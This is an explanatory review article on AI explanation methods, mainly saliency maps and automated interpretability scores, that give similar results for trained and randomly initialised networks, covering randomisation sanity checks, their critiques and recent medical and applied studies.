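# Explanation methods that are insensitive to the model they explain

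## What it means for an explanation to depend on the model

Neural networks learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A large network contains billions of numbers, and looking at them does not reveal why it labels one scan malignant and another healthy. Explanation methods are meant to make networks easier to understand. Each method takes a trained model, usually with an input, and returns an account of what the model does or represents. The account might be a picture marking the pixels that mattered, a label for an internal unit, or a paragraph of prose.

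Since at least 2018, researchers have repeatedly found explanation methods that give convincing accounts, or earn high evaluation scores, on networks that have learned nothing. These methods include images that highlight important pixels, classifiers that read grammar from a network's internal states, and diagrams of a network's supposed algorithm. A similar problem affects language models that describe another model's internal states in words. People use explanations for tasks that depend on the particular model, such as debugging it or checking it for bias, and an explanation that would be the same for an untrained network is no use for those tasks.

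### Trained and untrained networks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. The first layer receives an image or text as numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights and passes the result on. The vector of numbers that a layer computes for a given input is its activation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first layers of an image model might detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

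During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights a little at a time to reduce its errors over many examples, so what the network learns is stored in the weights. Before training, the weights are usually set at random, and a network in this state is called randomly initialised. It has the same architecture as the trained model, accepts the same inputs and produces activations at every layer, but its answers are not useful for the task.

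A random layer scrambles its input but doesn't necessarily destroy the information in it. Two different words enter as different vectors and usually leave as different vectors. This causes much of the trouble with explanation methods.

### An explanation as a function of model and input

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, write an explanation as a function of the model, the input, the predicted class and the method's own settings. Leaving out the last two, we can write an explanation as E(f, x), where f is the model and x the input, and ask how much E depends on f.

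*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy case in which the explanation depends entirely on the model, f. The model has two inputs and two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and is explained by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. This gradient is the pair (w₁, w₂). If training produced the weights 5 and 0.1, the explanation is that the first input matters far more. If the weights are then redrawn at random as 0.3 and 2, the explanation reverses.

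An edge detector, a standard image-processing routine that traces the outlines in a picture, is at the other extreme. If it is offered as an "explanation" of an image classifier, then E(f, x) = g(x), which doesn't depend on the model f. Adebayo and colleagues used one as a comparison because its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps, pictures that mark how much each pixel supposedly matters to a prediction.

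Many methods depend only partly on the model. Several multiply the gradient by the input, which makes the toy explanation (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). The weights still affect the explanation, but wherever an input is zero, the explanation is zero too, whatever the model has learned. For a picture of a white digit on a black background, the outline of the digit will show up in the map almost regardless of f.

At a minimum, the explanation should change substantially if we keep x fixed and replace f with a network f₀ built to lack the learned computation that the explanation is supposed to describe. Such a network is called a null model. The most common choice is the same architecture with random weights. Another is a network trained on shuffled labels, which memorises its examples but cannot learn any real relation between images and labels. Different null models test for different things, so choosing one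 is a design decision. A randomisation test runs the same explanation method on the trained model and on null models, then compares the results.

Nobody has the correct explanation of a trained network to compare a proposed one with, so every quality measure is indirect. Hedström and colleagues call this the challenge of unverifiability. Null models are valuable because their builders make sure the learned computation is absent, so any explanation that describes such a computation is known to be wrong.

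Requiring an explanation to change when the model changes is a weak demand. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that assign importance to input features, treats randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task at hand. For example, a program that scrambled a network's weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would pass, because it would produce a different pattern for every network.

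Failing a sensitivity test is more informative than passing one, but whether the failure matters depends on what the user needs. Every explanation method ignores some changes to the model or the data. Adebayo and colleagues call these the method's invariances, and they reject a method when an invariance conflicts with the user's purpose. For example, a method that ignores the model's weights can't help someone find a fault in them, but it can still be used by someone who only wants the outlines of the objects in a photograph.

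### Insensitive output and insensitive score

Researchers usually also compute a score meant to measure how good an explanation is. This score is a function, Q(E, f, x), of the explanation, the model and the input. Either the explanation or the score can therefore fail to depend on the model.

An explanation method has insensitive output when replacing the model with a network that has learned nothing hardly changes the explanation. The edge detector's output doesn't change at all, and some of the saliency maps that Adebayo and colleagues tested come close to this.

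A method has an insensitive score when its explanations may well change with the model, but the score used to validate them does not. This is harder to spot, and it accounts for most of the cases since 2025. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild another network's activations using only a few active units, called latents, from a very large set. A language model writes a description of each latent, and the auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model can use that description to predict where the latent is active. In many settings, trained and random networks had similar scores even though their latents differed. Latents from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those from trained networks became less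 tied to particular words in the deeper layers.

A description such as "active on the word *river*" can be accurate for a latent from a random network. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a random network still performs a basic computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input, and that the autoencoder may be describing that computation faithfully. The score measures only whether the description predicts the latent's activity, and the description does so for both the trained and the random network. The mistake is to take a high score as evidence that the model has learned the concept.

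Two more cases belong in this category. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) matched the internals of randomly initialised language models to the steps of an algorithm and reached 100% on the standard measure of fit. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines verbalizers, language models that receive another model's activations and describe them in text. It finds that a verbalizer can pass some evaluations using only the input text, without the activations.

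An explanation can be insensitive to the model even when the score used to evaluate it is not, and vice versa. Suppose a method produces the same outline of a bird for a trained network and a random one, and the outline is scored by deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring how far the network's confidence in "bird" falls. The trained network's confidence may fall sharply while the random network's barely changes, in which case the score depends on the model even though the explanation does not. Hedström and colleagues therefore test scores separately from explanations. By their standard, a good score should stay stable under minor disturbances and change under disruptive ones, including a disruption of the model.

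If only the score is insensitive to the model, the explanation method may still be finding something real, and a better score could show it. But a better score can't fix a method whose output is insensitive, because that output won't be useful for any purpose that depends on what the model learned.

### Instability and unfaithfulness

Insensitivity to the model is easy to confuse with other failures of explanation, such as fragility. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) call an interpretation fragile if someone can construct a second image that looks the same to a human and gets the same predicted label, but a substantially different explanation. They constructed such images for several popular saliency methods, shifting the highlighted region to parts of the picture that no person would consider relevant. This would concern a doctor who used the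 explanation to choose where to take a biopsy.

An explanation method is unstable if E(f, x) changes too much when the input x changes slightly, and insensitive if it changes too little when the model f changes completely. A method can have either fault without the other. Adebayo and colleagues found that the plain gradient map changes when the model's weights are random, but Ghorbani and colleagues could alter it greatly with small changes to the image. An edge detector's output is fairly stable under such changes but does not depend on the model at all. A researcher who selected methods for stability alone could prefer the edge detector.

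Insensitivity to the model is one kind of unfaithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that people tend to confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

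An explanation can depend on the model and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Users would still do better with this system, because the nicer-looking explanations would show them which answers are correct. The system would probably also pass a randomisation test, because an untrained network would be wrong more often and so get more punctuation.

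Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and a critic can always find some input on which it misleads. It is therefore easy to show that a method is not perfectly faithful. Insensitivity is a more serious flaw and is easier to check, because the check only requires comparing the model's explanations with those of a second network, without a theory of the model's "reasoning process".

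### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration of this kind comes from neuroscience. In a 2009 conference poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues described scanning a dead salmon with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. During the scan, they showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling, with 12 seconds of rest between showings.

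An fMRI scan divides the brain into small boxes called voxels, and the software runs a separate statistical test on each. Here it tested for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods, not between one emotion and another, as some retellings suggest. A difference counted as significant if the probability of one so large arising by chance was below 0.001 in at least three adjoining voxels. Many published studies used this threshold at the time. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant, and there was a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity. Bennett and colleagues' later journal article of the same title also reports a smaller cluster in the spinal column.

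If one test in a thousand comes out positive on pure noise, 8,064 tests should yield about eight false positives. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* puts the usual number of tests in a human scan above 100,000, which at the same threshold could mean up to 100 false voxels. Requiring a minimum cluster size gives limited protection, partly because noise is correlated between neighbouring voxels. Bennett and colleagues cite simulations that found clusters in random noise almost every time, using a somewhat looser threshold and a minimum of ten voxels.

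They then repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for multiple comparisons. One limits the probability of any false positive across all the tests, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. No voxel remained significant under either correction, even when they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

These corrections were already in every major software package, but between a quarter and two fifths of the fMRI studies in the five journals that Bennett and colleagues checked for 2008 had not used them. That share had fallen to about 10% by the time the salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*. People still cite the study as proof that fMRI is unreliable. *Go Figure*, an article on how neuroscientists present images, argues that the study's one simple message was to correct for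 multiple comparisons. It partly blames the misreading on the study's famous picture, which shows only the result before correction.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" narrowly, for cases where a full analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. It opens with a close replication of the original salmon study, using BERT, a language model, with fully random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews as input. Some of the many correlations between the model's activations and whether a review is positive pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. A correction for multiple comparisons should remove them, as it removed the apparent activity in the salmon's brain.

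*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes, small classifiers that read a property out of a model's activations, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. At every layer of a trained BERT, the probe beat random guessing by a margin too wide for any statistical correction to erase. But the paper also trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained model was significantly better than those copies, though the later layers were trending upwards. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead of sentiment, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Much of the information about a word's part of speech is already in the word's input vector, and it survives random layers.

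The salmon analysis picked up noise, so a second scan would most likely have put the active voxels somewhere else. A probe on a random network picks up real information, but that information comes from the text rather than from training. Collecting more sentences therefore only makes the result more certain. A stricter significance threshold doesn't help either, because it guards against chance, which did not produce the result. Comparing the result with a null model instead of random guessing does help. For a saliency map, there is often no significance threshold to correct, since the method returns a picture and not a set of significance tests.

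Comparison with a null model does not settle every question about an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces the deeper difficulty to identifiability, which is whether the available evidence singles out one explanation. The paper argues that the evidence does not do so for the most common questions about networks.

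## Saliency maps that barely change when the weights are randomised

Insensitivity to the model is easiest to see in saliency maps, because a researcher can compare the maps from a trained network and a randomised one by eye. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018 for several popular methods. Some maps changed a great deal and others hardly at all, and mathematical work explains much of the difference.

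The largest model was Inception v3, a standard object recogniser trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The other two, a small convolutional network and a network with no convolutions, were trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). On the digits, the convolutional network reached 99.2% accuracy and the other reached 98.7%.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" mainly tests explanation methods by randomising a network's weights in a cascade. It replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, then those of the layer below, and so on down to the input, which takes 17 steps for Inception v3. After each step it recomputes the map and compares it with the original. It also randomises one layer at a time, leaving the rest trained, to find out which layers each map depends on.

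"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measured the similarity between maps in four ways. The first two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare how two maps order the pixels by importance, computed once with the signs of the values and once without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and structure, and the fourth compares the directions of local edges. Maps of pure noise scored close to zero on nearly all of these measures, so a high score is evidence that two maps are similar.

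### How the maps work

An image classifier computes a score for each class. Here, x is the list of pixel values and S(x) is the score for one class, such as "bird". The maps below rely on backpropagation, which works backwards from the score, layer by layer, to find how much changing each unit or pixel would change the score.

- The plain gradient, ∂S/∂x, gives each pixel the rate at which the score changes with that pixel. These maps tend to look noisy. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps of many slightly disturbed copies of the image.
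- Input times gradient, x ⊙ ∂S/∂x, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value (⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication).
- Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image x̄, usually black, and fades in the real image. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between image and baseline: (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα. This helps when a score has levelled off, so that even important pixels have small gradients.
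- Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but throws away negative values on the way back through the network.
- Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, which slides small filters over its input and produces a stack of coarse grids Aᵏ. The method averages the score's gradient over each grid to get a weight αₖ, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part of Σ αₖAᵏ. The result is a blurry heat map.
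- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail.

### The 2018 experiments

Adebayo and colleagues used three main kinds of network. The largest was Inception v3, a standard object recogniser trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The other two were a small convolutional network and a network with no convolutions, which they trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). On the digits, the convolutional network reached 99.2% accuracy and the other reached 98.7%.

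In the main test they randomised weights in a cascade, starting with the output layer and adding the next layer down at each step until they reached the input. This took 17 steps for Inception v3. After each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. They also randomised one layer at a time and left the rest trained, to find out which layers each map depends on.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measured the similarity between maps in four ways. Two used Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two maps order the pixels by importance, once with the signs of the values and once without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and structure, and the fourth compares the directions of local edges. Maps of pure noise scored close to zero on these measures, so a high value indicates real similarity.

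Adebayo and colleagues found that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random, and counted both methods as passing. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change, however much of the network was randomised. They also trained a network to estimate a child's age from a skeletal X-ray. Its guided backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights.

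The claim that the maps did not change was too strong. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed a bug in the 2018 code that kept both guided maps identical when the early layers were random. The bug may also have affected the X-ray example. With their own code, the guided backpropagation map still did not change when they randomised the last layer, which turns the network's features into a prediction. The method therefore still fails, but its maps do depend on the early layers.

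The results for integrated gradients and input times gradient depended on the measure. A viewer could still make out the bird in the Inception v3 maps after several blocks were randomised, and the unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and the edge measure all stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A researcher who only looks at the maps, or ignores the signs, would therefore miss most of the change. Grad-CAM's pass also depends on the measure, since by SSIM its maps stayed about as similar as the guided ones. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object more generally that the choice of tasks confounds the test.

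For the second null model, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. On new images these networks did no better than guessing. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps also changed, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. The input-times-gradient and integrated-gradients maps changed sign in places but kept the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

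Guided backpropagation and its variants were the least sensitive to randomisation, and their maps also looked the most like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, because edges often fall on the object that a person thinks the network should be using, so the person accepts them as the reason for the prediction.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also shows how edges can appear without any training. Its example is a network with one random 3×3 filter that adds up the positive responses across the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby filter positions are active. In a flat region the pattern of activity is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the convolutional architecture alone is enough to make the edge show up in the map.

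### Why input times gradient keeps the outline

The example below uses a strip of four pixels, with a bright object in the middle and black on either side. Its gradients are made up for illustration.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained network | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Gradient, random network | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Input times gradient, trained | 0 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
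| Input times gradient, random | 0 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two gradients have little in common, yet both products are zero at pixels 1 and 4 and non-zero at pixels 2 and 3. Any other gradient that is non-zero there would give the same outline. If we ignore the signs, both products rank the pixels in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. When we include the signs, it is −1. Another random gradient could just as easily match the signs from the trained model. Over thousands of pixels the agreements and disagreements roughly cancel, so the signed correlation can fall to zero while the picture looks much the same.

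Adebayo and colleagues ran the same check on real images, multiplying each by random vectors instead of the gradient. The structure of the image dominated the result, especially for images that are mostly zeros, such as the digits. Integrated gradients with a black baseline has the same problem, because the factor (x − x̄) is zero at every black pixel.

The zeros can be defended, because a pixel with value zero contributes nothing to a weighted sum, whatever its weight. But the outline then comes from the image, and a viewer learns nothing from it about the training. The product can also hide something the network learned. The trained gradient in the table is largest at pixel 4, so brightening that pixel would raise the score most, but the map is blank there. A network that tells a 3 from an 8 presumably relies on the gaps on the left side of the 3, and in a white-on-black image this map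 must be zero in those gaps.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Most of the networks in these studies use a unit called a ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Ordinary backpropagation sends a gradient back through a ReLU only if the unit was active for the image. Guided backpropagation also requires the gradient arriving from the layer above to be positive. This makes the saliency maps much cleaner.

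In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why guided backpropagation produces a clean picture. They proved that in a random three-layer convolutional network with enough filters, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

Each filter is a random vector, and for each patch of the image, the first condition keeps only the filters that respond positively to that patch. These filters all point partly in the patch's direction, so averaging them cancels their other components and leaves the patch. In the plain gradient, each filter also has a random weight from the layer above. About half of those weights are negative, so the sum cancels to noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the patch remains, and the patches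 together make up the image.

The number of filters this takes grows with filter size, and convolutional filters are small. For 3×3 filters with three colour channels, around a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. The effect nearly disappears without local filters. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Training does change the result somewhat. In a random VGG-16, a deeper image classifier, guided backpropagation recovered every fine detail of a photograph of a cat. In the trained version, patches without edges or other familiar patterns disappeared from the map, which removed some of the background. Nie and colleagues got nearly the same map when they kept the trained convolutional layers but randomised the final layers, so the missing background doesn't show that the network was concentrating on the cat.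 They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the trained network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed significantly, but the guided map barely changed.

### Why many backward rules lose the later layers

Guided backpropagation is one of several methods that replace the gradient with a custom rule. Others, including common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), pass a quantity called relevance back from the class score and keep only the positive contributions at each layer. The relevance at each layer is the relevance at the layer above multiplied by a matrix with no negative entries, so the final map comes from multiplying many such matrices together.

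Sixt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix. A rank-one matrix maps every vector onto the same line, so the results differ only in length or sign. Researchers usually rescale saliency maps before displaying them, which removes the differences in length, so the starting vector has almost no influence on the picture.

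Relevance maps for different classes can become nearly identical within a few layers. Suppose each layer has two units. The first sends 80% of its relevance to the first unit below and 20% to the second, and the second sends 30% and 70%. For "cat", all the relevance starts on the first unit, and for "dog", all of it starts on the second. One layer down, the relevances are (0.80, 0.20) for cat and (0.30, 0.70) for dog. After five layers they are (0.61, 0.39) and (0.58, 0.42), and after ten they agree to within about 0.001, so the map no longer shows which class it started from.

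Results on real networks were similar. On VGG-16, the converging methods gave almost identical maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen one, with SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. One LRP variant gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image. Of the modified rules, only DeepLIFT passed. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, as the theory predicts. Guided backpropagation also failed. The proof doesn't cover it directly because discarding negative gradients is not a matrix multiplication.

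They suggest three reasons why few people had noticed. Without a correct explanation for comparison, it is easy to blame an odd-looking map on the network rather than on the explanation method. The usual test images also contain only one kind of object, so a map that doesn't depend on the class still highlights the right object. And in some applications it may not matter much if a map ignores the later layers. Their example is predicting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, where simple local features are enough.

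Recent methods can still have this problem. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces a new LRP-type method, finds its maps insensitive to the last three layers of VGG-16, and attributes this to exploding gradients caused by non-negative weight matrices.

### Looking for faults with saliency maps

People often use saliency maps to catch a network that gets the right answer for a bad reason, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately trained networks to have such faults. In one case, they put a hospital tag on every hand X-ray of a child before puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. They called a network faulty if adding the tag to other images changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, and normal if adding such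 marks changed its answer less than 10% of the time.

They compared the maps by SSIM, treating scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. An ideal map for the faulty network on a tagged image would mark only the tag.

| Map | Faulty network, tagged images: similarity to the tag-only map | Untagged images: similarity between faulty and normal networks | Normal network, tagged images: similarity to the tag-only map |
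|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Guided backpropagation is the best at finding the fault in the first column. But the last column shows that it also marks the tag for a network that doesn't use it, so part of its success probably comes from drawing anything with sharp edges. The middle column covers an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look at images without one. In this case, guided backpropagation produces very similar maps for both networks. The other methods' maps differ more, but the engineer normally has only one network to look at, and a map of an untagged image can't point to a tag. All four methods performed poorly when the fault was a blurred background instead of a tag.

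In an experiment in the same paper, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among people not warned of a possible fault, those who saw only a faulty model's predictions gave it a median rating of 4, and those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a 3. The maps had some effect, but 3 is still a neutral rating, and warning people about the possible fault did not lower it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, uses a different evaluation method and argues that some explanations may be effective at finding unknown faults.

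Medical researchers also use saliency maps to locate disease. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on chest X-rays. The best for pneumonia was XRAI, which scores regions instead of single pixels. It scored 0.519 on a precision-recall measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.596 for a network trained specifically to locate the disease. Averaging the boxes that marked pneumonia in earlier patients, without using the new X-ray, scored 0.465, which was better than the other seven methods. SmoothGrad maps from a network with randomised weights located pneumonia better than those from the trained network.

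In tests by Arun and colleagues, XRAI was the best method at finding disease, but it failed the randomisation test on both datasets because its maps depended too little on the trained weights. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed, unlike in the 2018 study. A method passed if, after all the weights were randomised, its map resembled the original less than maps of different patients resemble each other. Chest X-rays look much alike, so this standard may be generous.

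A saliency map can also depend on the model and still not help catch its errors. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two chest X-ray classifiers on data from one American hospital and tested them there, at a second American hospital and at two in Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the diseases the classifiers flagged were false alarms. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, since randomising the convolutional network's output layer produced maps with a correlation of only 0.03 with the originals. But on images that radiologists had also marked, the map's peak fell inside the diseased area at most 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

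Chapagai and colleagues then tried to predict which answers were wrong, using the classifier's own confidence plus a measure of how strongly the map concentrated on the chest. Their results rule out a gain of more than 0.011 at any site from adding this measure, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Vietnam, it made error detection worse for the convolutional network. None of this measures harm to patients directly, but they also cite a randomised study of clinicians in which showing explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

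### Use and testing in 2025 and 2026

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) report in *Signal or noise?* that clinical researchers still routinely use saliency maps to check whether a network relies on medically meaningful parts of a heart recording, or to look for new signs of poorly understood diseases, but rarely test the maps beyond a few examples. Arends and colleagues compared 12 methods on 90 networks that read electrocardiograms. When they randomised the weights of one of these networks, most maps lost nearly all correlation with the originals, but those from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation kept some correlation even when every layer was random.

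SmoothGrad was nevertheless the best at identifying data that the networks needed. When Arends and colleagues disturbed the 30% of each recording that it ranked highest, performance fell from above 0.95 to about 0.50, which is chance level. When they disturbed Grad-CAM's top 30%, performance was still 0.92. The two tests therefore give conflicting results for both methods, and a researcher who ran only one could choose the wrong method.

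Many papers that apply or introduce a saliency method now include a randomisation test, but they disagree on what counts as passing. *FedXCrop* (2026), on crop disease, reports a rank correlation of 0.75 for SmoothGrad after randomising the final classifier and 0.26 after randomising the whole network. It concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and that readers should be careful with its good scores for locating diseased spots. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) reports 0.56 for its steering maps after randomising the whole network, more than twice the *FedXCrop* figure, but concludes that the maps depend substantially on the trained weights.

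The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which builds a map into a medical image classifier, found a cosine similarity of 0.963 between the trained and random versions of the map, which suggests it hardly changed. But the two versions shared only 10.9% of their most important tenth of patches, close to the 10% expected by chance. The paper explains that cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth maps with no negative values. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because it too can stay deceptively high. *LAYER* (2025), an ultrasound study of back pain, checks only whether the average strength of its saliency scores drops when the weights are random, so a method that produced the same map with weaker scores would pass.

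A saliency map that looks like the output of an edge detector can still depend on the model's weights. The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) look like this, so the paper compared the regions selected for trained and fully random networks on 100 ImageNet photographs. Their overlap was only 0.042, where 1 would mean identical regions.

*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* interprets such correlations better by comparing each one with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the agreement between maps of two different images of the same disease, and the ceiling is the agreement between maps from two halves of the paper's set of trained output layers. A correlation of 0.56 is a large drop from a ceiling of 0.95 but a very small one from a ceiling of 0.60.

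## What the weight-randomisation test does and does not show

Critics of the randomisation test mostly accept its premise that nobody should debug a model with an explanation that doesn't depend on it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) agree with this in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and later critics say much the same. The dispute is about whether similar maps from a trained and a random network mean the explanation method is at fault, and whether different maps count in its favour.

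### A random network still processes the image

Yona and Greenfeld point out that when a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a random network may represent the digit quite well. A map that highlights the digit could therefore be a reasonable account of that network, as it is of the trained one. The two maps would then match without any fault in the method. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues had themselves conjectured that low-level features dominate the maps, and that the architecture strongly shapes those features even without training.

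Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examine the middle of the cascade, when the upper layers are random but the lower ones are still trained. The network can be written as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g the randomised upper part. If φ doesn't depend on a pixel, neither does f, whatever the weights of g. An accurate map must therefore assign that pixel no importance before or after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest, a lake surface and a patch of grass stayed unimportant in the maps, while the outline of a fish stayed important.

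Strong activations also tend to stay influential when the weights are randomised. Binder and colleagues prove a theorem about a single neuron whose weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. Suppose two groups have the same number of inputs, and every activation in the strong group is at least ten times as large as any in the weak group. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the theorem implies that the weak group's matches or exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. With nine weak inputs for every strong one, the limit is about 9%. Their maps of whole networks show the same pattern.

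Some architectures also let information bypass the randomised layer. A ResNet has skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the originals. A faithful map should hardly change if the prediction hardly changes.

Under these arguments, some similarity is acceptable partway through the cascade, but not after every weight is random, because no trained φ is left by then. The ResNet example is also milder than the usual test, which randomises the output layer first. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) found that randomising that layer alone reduced the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 to chance.

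Yona and Greenfeld's point about the digit does apply to a fully random network. But if accurate maps of the trained and random networks look the same, they leave out whatever training changed, so they can't help someone find a fault in what the network learned. This is enough to support Adebayo and colleagues' argument, since they claim only that such methods are unfit for certain tasks, not that every map is false.

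### Preprocessing, similarity measures and the order of layers

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied to the workshop paper in a short note about that method. The black pixels, which make up about 80% of a typical MNIST image, score zero, and these shared zeros inflate the rank correlation when the signs of the scores are removed. Two vectors of otherwise random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are zero in the same places.

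When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero here too. When they dropped the signs and compared only the non-black pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4. That is about as low as the measure can go here, because multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors gives 0.424 on average.

They don't claim that integrated gradients is trustworthy, only that the experiment did not show it to be untrustworthy. They also concede that people look at the picture, not the correlation, so a viewer who can't see the signs may still be misled. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still randomises from the output layer downwards and compares maps by the unsigned measure, absolute rank correlation.

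The order in which the layers are randomised also affects the results. Hedström and colleagues compared the usual top-down order with a bottom-up one that starts at the input. Accuracy collapsed immediately either way, but under the bottom-up order every method's maps changed faster, and the methods differed less from one another. Guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected by the weights, looked much more sensitive. The ranking of methods changed only slightly.

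This fits Sixt and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation depends on the early layers but not on the last one. A bottom-up test randomises the early layers first, so it can hide a method's insensitivity to the later ones. A researcher who wants to know whether a map reflects the final decision still has a reason to randomise from the top down.

### The choice of task

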